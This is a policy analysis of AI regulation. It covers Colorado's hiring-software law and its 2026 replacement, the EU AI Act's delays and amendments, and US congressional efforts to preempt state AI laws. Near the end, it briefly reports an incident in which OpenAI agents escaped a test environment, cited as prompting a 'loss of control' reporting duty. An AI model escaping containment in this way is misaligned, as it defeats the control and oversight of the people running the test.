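The technology association used the same fact to oppose the right of appeal. Because people would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision, it argued, they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". That would be a real burden for an employer that rejects thousands of people. But applicants' inability to detect discrimination is also a reason to make someone else look for the pattern. The impact assessments were meant to do this, but they were a weak tool because the law did not prescribe a test.

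Consumer advocates wanted a stronger law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, criticised its weak enforcement and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. He still thought it was as good as he could hope for because, by his account, it began as an HR technology company's model bill. The company, Workday, said it had not dealt with Colorado's legislators, but it congratulated Polis on the law and hoped other states would follow, so the technology industry was not united against regulation.

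### From the governor's signature to the 2025 delay

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes him as writing that a patchwork of state laws could "tamper innovation" and complaining of a "complex compliance regime". Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports that he also objected to regulating the results of AI "regardless of intent". That objection has little to do with innovation, and it is weaker than it sounds because American employment law already prohibits some practices with unintended discriminatory effects.

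Less than a month later, the law's main sponsor agreed to change it. In an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024), Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez wrote that local businesses had warned of high costs, job losses and trouble raising capital. The three promised to narrow the definition of AI, to focus on developers instead of the smaller companies that use their software, and to replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations after the fact. They also redefined the right of appeal so that people would appeal to the attorney general instead of the company that had turned them down. An appeal by the woman in Denver might then have led to an investigation, but nobody would have had to review her application again.

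This is Colorado's clearest example of the innovation argument changing what an applicant was meant to receive. But the letter had no legal force, and legislators never enacted that version of the appeal.

A task force of legislators, companies and advocates then met six times. Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy law, describes the task force's members as splitting into industry and public-interest blocs. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the disputes by how hard they would be to settle. The hardest included the duty of care, the right of appeal, the small-business exemption and whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the state could act. Impact assessments were among the easier ones. The proposed changes to them concerned only when a company would have to do one, and the task force did not list abolishing them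 as an option at that stage.

Legislators adjourned in May 2025 without changing the law. Polis put AI on the agenda of a special session in August, called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. State and local governments use such software too, and Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about costs to them as well as to businesses. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

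The talks nearly produced a deal. It would have simplified disclosure, let people correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, Alamosa Citizen reported. It failed over liability. Rodriguez proposed joint and several liability, which can require either company to pay in full for harm that both caused. Industry leaders warned that AI development would rush out of Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. But as with SB 1047 in California, the law would still have applied to a developer that moved away and kept selling in the state.

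Brianna Titone, a Democratic representative who sponsored the 2024 law, said the large technology companies "don't want to be responsible". Rodriguez's bill was facing defeat, so he reduced it to a delay of the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Titone took her name off it.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis appointed a working group, which agreed unanimously on a new framework in March 2026. In KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), Titone said there had been "many caveats" to the yes votes. Rodriguez said his priorities were access to information about the decision and a chance to correct it. He did not mention the duty to prevent discrimination, which had been the stated purpose of his 2024 law.

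In April, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April. Legislators passed the replacement on 12 May, eleven days after the first entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the bill, and Polis signed it two days later. They moved faster than in 2024, when business groups complained of haste, but the working group had already done much of the negotiating.

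By then the dispute no longer divided companies from consumers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill at a Senate hearing on 5 May, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch, a disability-rights coalition and a teachers' union. The state chamber of commerce and the American Innovators Network asked for amendments, as did Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and a regional labour council. The summary lists no witness against the bill, and the committee approved it 5–0. Some civil-rights groups may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect to a stronger one that might never do so.

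People bargained over the rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review, and all four survived in some form. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the requirement for impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Developers no longer have to tell employers how they tested a system for discrimination, and the law does not define "algorithmic discrimination". An applicant can find out more easily than before 2024 that software helped to reject her, but the law does not require anyone to check whether the software rejects people like her more often.

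The innovation argument was probably one reason that question dropped out. Polis and the business groups had used it since 2024, and at the 2026 signing he said that replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to other pressures, namely the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws (see "The federal fight over state AI laws") and Europe's decision to delay its own. The lawsuit may explain the speed of the final vote but cannot explain the working group's proposal, which came before the suit. Complaints about vague drafting also had some merit, although legislators could have clarified the impact assessments without abolishing them.

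### Rules and enforcement from January 2027

The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision and how correction and human review will work. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules and for an analysis of their costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's department had said that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but the Chamber objected that this promise would not bind the department. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

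xAI's lawsuit was still going on in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the date on which companies must comply.

Only the attorney general can enforce the applicant's new rights. Before suing over a violation that can be fixed, he must normally give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work for the year to June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the department must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.

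## The EU AI Act: from fundamental rights to simplification

While Colorado's legislators were replacing their law in 2026, the European Union was postponing its own rules on AI in hiring and lending. Those rules are part of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's original duties remain, but some of the most important now start later, and a few are weaker.

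### Which uses of AI are dangerous?

The Commission began by asking which uses of AI threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The more dangerous the use, the more the law demands. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes four tiers:

- **Prohibited:** uses that the EU considers unacceptable, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
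- **High-risk:** uses that are legal if companies meet strict requirements.
- **Transparency risk:** chatbots and deepfakes, for example, where people must be told that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal or no risk:** everything else, which the Act leaves alone.

The high-risk tier has two parts. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in them. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses such a system to help choose staff must tell applicants.

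The law always had purposes besides protecting rights. Its legal basis is the EU's power to create a single market, and its first article also mentions support for innovation. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and gaining the benefits of AI. He notes that legislators had already passed over the broader question of whether an AI system fits the values of the community that will live with it.

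### General-purpose models and the 2023 compromise

A law that sorts AI by use is hard to apply to a model that customers can use for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Each developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, regardless of how customers used the model.

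Two weeks later, business leaders replied with an open letter headed *Artificial Intelligence*. RTÉ's *Draft EU AI rules could hurt Europe* (2023) reported that more than 160 executives signed it, though a few of the signatories were professors. Shin's *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (2023) listed Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens among them. The letter warned that "disproportionate compliance costs", which it did not estimate, would drive companies and investors abroad and leave Europe less productive than the United States.

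The signatories supported some regulation. They wrote that a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release were "requirements that must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body. Requiring safety tests before release would go further than California's SB 53 does today, so the main disagreement was over how much to write into the statute.

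All three founders of Mistral, a Paris company that was then about two months old, signed the letter. So did Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral. The company hoped to compete with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

In November, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in an informal negotiating document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They supported a comprehensive law but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, and they opposed "un-tested norms", as TechInformed reported. Developers would publish model cards describing a model's capabilities and limitations. A European authority might monitor compliance later if developers broke the codes, according to The Decoder.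 On paper, the three governments asked less of developers than the executives had accepted in June.

In the text reprinted by Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. That is true of biased hiring, which depends on what an employer does with a model, but it is less convincing for the dangers that California's SB 1047 addressed, which come from what a model can do. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, added the innovation argument, saying that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

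Trade associations made the same argument. CCIA Europe and 14 other groups asked negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose models. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". But a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

Critics blamed lobbying by Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha for the governments' position. The timing and Cédric O's connections make this plausible for France, but a government that wants a national AI champion could be wary of new duties without any lobbying. The three countries also had leverage, because they had enough of the EU's population to block the law if one more government joined them.

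Negotiators settled on two levels of duty in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

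The compute threshold answered the complaint that nobody could measure "high-impact", although it measures the size of a training run and not the danger. The Act also kept the codes, as a way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties. Those duties are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the three governments did not get self-regulation. The Act dropped Parliament's demand that *every* foundation-model developer reduce risks to rights and safety. A person harmed through a smaller model now depends mostly on the rules for whoever put it to use.

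### Draghi, Vance and "stop the clock"

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi gave the Commission a report on why the European economy was falling behind. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, blamed scarce venture capital, fragmented national markets and expensive energy as well as regulation. He called for €750 billion to €800 billion a year in extra investment. He also worried that overlaps between the Act and the GDPR would leave European companies out of early advances in AI. Amending a law costs much less than the investment he called for, which may help explain why politicians took up his criticism of regulation so quickly.

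US Vice President JD Vance added outside pressure in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised the costs that the GDPR and the EU's law on online platforms impose on American firms. Europe was already changing course by then, since Draghi's report had come out five months earlier. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised simpler rules. That week the Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive (see "Liability: who pays for harm").

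In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The Commission's spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood. In November the Commission proposed postponing those rules.

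The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package also covered the GDPR, cookie rules and the Data Act, and that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. For high-risk AI, the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates.

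Some lobbyists asked for the pause to cover general-purpose models too, and for a legal duty on regulators to enforce the Act in the spirit of innovation. Parliament had put such a duty in its negotiating text. The duty closely resembled the "innovation principle" that companies had sought since 2013, but the final law includes neither the duty nor the wider pause.

### What the EU adopted in 2026

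Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments approved them on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table compares the main changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) with the original Act.

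| Change | Kind | Who lost, kept or gained protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 | Date | Job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants wait 16 months longer |
| Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 | Date | Patients and other users wait a year longer |
| Companies must support their staff's AI literacy, not ensure a sufficient level of it | Duty, weakened | Staff, and the people on whom they use AI, lose a firmer guarantee of training |
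| "Safety component" excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency | Definition, narrowed | Users keep protection if a failure would endanger them |
| A company that exempts its own system from the high-risk rules registers fewer details | Duty, weakened | The public can still see the system, but not a summary of the company's reasons |
| Machinery moves to its own safety law | Duty, moved | Factory workers depend on equivalent rules that the Commission must have in force by August 2028 |
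| Equality bodies request documents through market regulators | Duty, rerouted | People facing discrimination keep this route, with an extra step |
| AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material, become illegal | Duty, added | Women and children in particular gained protection on 2 December 2026 |

Postponing the duties also means that more systems can avoid them permanently, which the table doesn't show. Under both versions of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose one company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028. The rival must check its training data and document its system. The first company can keep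 selling new copies of the old design to private employers without doing either, and the 2026 text makes this explicit.

The exemption could also slow innovation, because a company that significantly improves an old product loses it, much as a French firm takes on new duties when it hires a fiftieth employee. The amendments address a related problem with company size by extending some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, so that a growing company does not face the full requirements all at once.

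The EU kept the general-purpose model rules and their timetable. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the applicable parts of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of content generators already on the market got four more months to mark their output as AI-generated. Legislators also strengthened central enforcement by making the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with the power to inspect offices and impose fines.

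The new ban on sexual images covers apps made to produce them. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. This puts a duty on the developer as well as on the person who misuses the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act should regulate only applications.

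### How much did missing standards explain?

The main practical reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires developers, for example, to make a system appropriately accurate, and standards are supposed to turn such requirements into tests that an engineer can run. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a standard, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

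The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, and published the first document, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Companies had seen these problems coming. In October 2023, before Draghi or Vance had spoken on the subject, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked for a 48-month transition, partly so that standards would be ready. A 48-month transition from the Act's entry into force would end in August 2028, when the last high-risk duties now begin.

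The amendments even delayed regulatory sandboxes, which are meant to help innovators by letting companies test new systems under official supervision. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the sandboxes as proof that the Act supports innovation. The original Act required every member state to have one by August 2026, and the amendments moved the deadline to August 2027. A government concerned only with competitiveness would have had no reason to want this postponement, so administrative delay probably contributed.

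But missing standards don't justify every part of the postponement. Employers don't need an engineering standard to tell applicants that software will help rank them, yet that duty was also postponed to December 2027. Guidance on which systems count as high-risk was late too, and officials could argue that employers needed it first. But Annex III is clear enough about well-known cases, such as software that ranks applicants, that legislators could have kept the original date for notice in those cases.

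Standards explain even less about the changes to duties and definitions. The regulation's preamble says instead that the literacy duty burdened smaller firms, that the old definition of a safety component was too broad, and that machinery makers faced overlapping laws. The first reason is the innovation argument, made in terms of compliance costs. The other two are partly about clear drafting, which even supporters of strict rules might want.

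### A corrected timetable or a new measure of the law?

Supporters of the amendments say Europe corrected an unworkable timetable. Parliament said the changes would help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found serious practical hurdles and looked for ways to simplify the Act without weakening its protective purpose. It drew on 15 interviews and a workshop that included civil-society groups as well as companies. Its findings are evidence that lobbyists weren't the only ones with complaints about the Act, though 15 interviews are too few to show how common each problem was.

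Some critics of the Act think the innovation argument achieved too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU gained time but left the overregulation in place. If she is right that little changed, it is hard to say that competitiveness has replaced rights as the law's purpose.

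The opposite reading is that the measure of success changed even where the text did not. In 2021 the Commission asked which uses of AI could hurt people. In 2025 it promoted its amendments by citing €5 billion in savings for businesses, a figure that covers the whole package. That figure doesn't include what an applicant might lose if biased software rejects her during the extra 16 months. The German news site Netzpolitik reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment.

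The evidence supports the first reading for most of the delay and the second for how the Commission presented its case. Neither reading fully explains why the Commission refused a pause in July 2025 and proposed one in November. Between those dates the second standards deadline passed, but companies, Draghi and Washington also pressed the Commission for months, and all of this made a pause more likely.

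According to the preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. If they are ready and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards will not explain the delay.

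## The federal fight over state AI laws

The EU's 27 countries share one AI Act. Congress has passed no equivalent, so American states such as California and Colorado have written their own laws. In May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress focused on which government may make AI law rather than what a national law should require. They proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal requirements to replace the state laws.

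### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could keep laws that made AI easier to use, and general laws on matters such as fraud. Colorado could not have enforced its law on hiring software, and SB 53, which California passed four months later, would have had no effect. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Congress would have replaced such laws with "essentially nothing".

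On 20 May more than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Two days later the House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though party leaders would probably have found another vote or dropped the moratorium.

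Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But every part of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds.

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban. They agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

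Cruz voted for the deletion, so the count overstates how many senators opposed the idea. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, attributes the defeat to how Republicans drafted the ban to fit the budget rules, and denies that almost all senators oppose blocking state AI laws. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back.

### Children, performers and the Republican split

Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state, the centre of country music, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers against AI imitations of their voices. The agreed text exempted such laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This condition would have turned the innovation argument into a legal test. A company could have asked a court to weigh a law protecting children against the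 burden on AI developers, and the court might have set the protection aside because it slowed AI development.

A Republican can accept that rules slow invention and still care more about a child's safety or a singer's ownership of her voice. Voters can also easily picture the people these issues affect, and many conservatives distrust the companies on the other side. Republican states had their own laws to defend. Texas, for example, prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Republican governors also objected on the principle that states should govern themselves.

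Blackburn wanted Congress to protect children and privacy before it stopped states from doing so, and she later proposed a national framework of her own. Her dispute with Cruz was largely about which should come first, and Adam Thierer and Neil Richards ended up having the same disagreement at the House hearing that September.

### Trump's order of December 2025

In November 2025 President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal group. Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a new ban to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order with the stated aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones".

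A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the laws the administration found onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether their own powers overrode state rules. He singled out Colorado's 2024 law in the order.

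Trump also told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. He told them not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, a sign that Blackburn's side had won a lasting concession. The White House published its framework for the law on 20 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's briefing, noted that the framework did not change any company's legal obligations.

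The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits and lost money can still affect legislators deciding whether to pass a law. Colorado replaced its AI law five months after the order, though its business groups and governor had wanted changes since 2024.

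### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her to act. Because Obernolte needed a Democratic partner, negotiators again discussed what companies must do.

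The draft applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. If a developer of such a model had more than $50 million in revenue, it would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed private auditor every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

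The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires neither check. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and have a budget of $100 million a year. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls this an order of magnitude more than the present $15 million, though it is about seven times as much.

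Bullock found that the draft set penalties for a company that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records, but did not clearly penalise one that ignored the auditor's findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office adds that nobody could sue auditors over losses caused by a model they had audited. An auditor's main penalty for a careless audit would be losing its licence.

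In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. It also named two California laws that would lose force with no equivalent federal requirement to replace them. One requires companies to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and the draft replaced that requirement with voluntary standards. The other, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Obernolte's summary of the new federal reports lists intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments but not training data. Writers could still sue a company for copying their books, but they would lose one way of finding out about the copying.

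The draft's federal duties also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its ban on state laws covered the development of any model. If a company trained a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, a state could not require it to be tested for help with making viruses, and the new federal duties would not apply. Governor Newsom had warned about smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

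### Where development ends

The draft left states free to regulate how people sell and use AI, so its reach depended on what counted as "development". The draft defined the term to include setting training goals, fine-tuning a model and testing it before release.

A state law might forbid companion chatbots from discussing sex with children. A company might comply by adding a filter that checks each message, which is part of running the product. If filters fail too often, it can comply only by retraining the model, which is development. Whether Congress would have blocked the law depends on whether the law is read as regulating how the product is run or how the model is developed.

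Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law stopped states from doing. By the same reasoning, he thinks the draft would almost certainly have blocked the Texas law on impersonating children and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. It might also have blocked many states' chatbot laws. The sponsors could reply that the word "specifically" protects laws aimed at the finished product. No court has interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption statute.

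### The case for one national rule

Thierer argues that one state's training rule affects people who have no vote there. Bullock adds that only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to deal with AI if it becomes a grave national-security problem within ten years. Such expertise takes years to build, so Bullock thinks Congress should start building it before it is needed. This argument carries extra weight because Bullock works on AI safety and thinks the June draft would do more harm than good as written.

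Bullock uses Illinois as his example. Its law requires audits of the largest developers, but the developers choose and pay the auditors, so the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The law gives Illinois no power to write detailed rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and withdraw licences. California has a similar difficulty with disclosure. Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a barebones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

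The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker here, at least for now, because the three states' frontier laws share much of their wording. One difference is that California gives a company 15 days to report most serious incidents and the other two give it 72 hours, but reporting within 72 hours satisfies all three. Compliance costs would rise if states began to require different tests of the same model, which Richards conceded to the House would be very challenging.

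These points all support a strong federal law, but not blocking state laws while Congress does nothing, as the moratorium and the December order set out to do.

### Objections from states, unions and child-safety groups

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress rarely acts and that states have filled the gap. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". States now compete to improve on one another's laws, and under the draft none could have gone further than federal law.

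Bullock worries more about laws that nobody has written yet. States would probably pass stricter laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI grows more capable, and the draft would have blocked them during those years. Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a safeguard that would force Congress to return to the subject. That may be right, but Congress could then renew the ban.

Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have given workers some benefit by requiring employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate its share of the lost jobs. But if Bullock is right about Colorado, applicants rejected by software could have lost their new rights to an explanation and a human review.

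The bargain was worse for child-safety groups, which would have risked losing state chatbot laws in exchange for a federal law about catastrophes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft did not do that for children.

Opposition also came from the White House, which was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Days before that report, Trump had signed an order that made federal review of new models voluntary (see "Licensing: who may build and release a model").

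### The FRONTIER Act and the summer's incidents

In late July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its limit on states is much narrower, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, but they could protect minors and regulate the companies and people who use AI. The table compares the five main attempts.

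| Attempt | State laws it would block | Federal duties in their place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Similar laws for five years, with exemptions, in states that take the money | None |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and funding threats | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing any AI model, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months |
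| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders |

The new bill would require yearly audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. It would require continuous assessment by a licensed auditor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

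Under the auditor's benchmark, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A hypothetical model with expected benefits of $2 trillion and a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $1 trillion. Whoever estimates the benefits can therefore decide the result, and senators had heard estimates for human-level AI in the quadrillions. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable, but here a private auditor would do it on behalf of people who might bear the risk without sharing the benefits.

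The bill appeared the same week the public learned of the OpenAI agents' escape from a test environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's summary lists "loss of control" as an incident even if no one is hurt, so the bill might have required a report on the escape where California saw no such duty.

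The escape probably had little influence on the text, since the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising it. Objections to the June draft explain more of the changes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement but complained that it still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The sponsors had also removed the layoff notices from this version.

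The incidents seem to have had more effect on Congress's willingness to legislate. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that by mid-September lawmakers were more open to regulating AI development, though a law might not come quickly.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

The companies and investors who wanted one national rule also tried to elect people who would vote for it. They used super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic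 and supports stronger safeguards.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier AI law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little on the issue, except perhaps as a warning to other state legislators.

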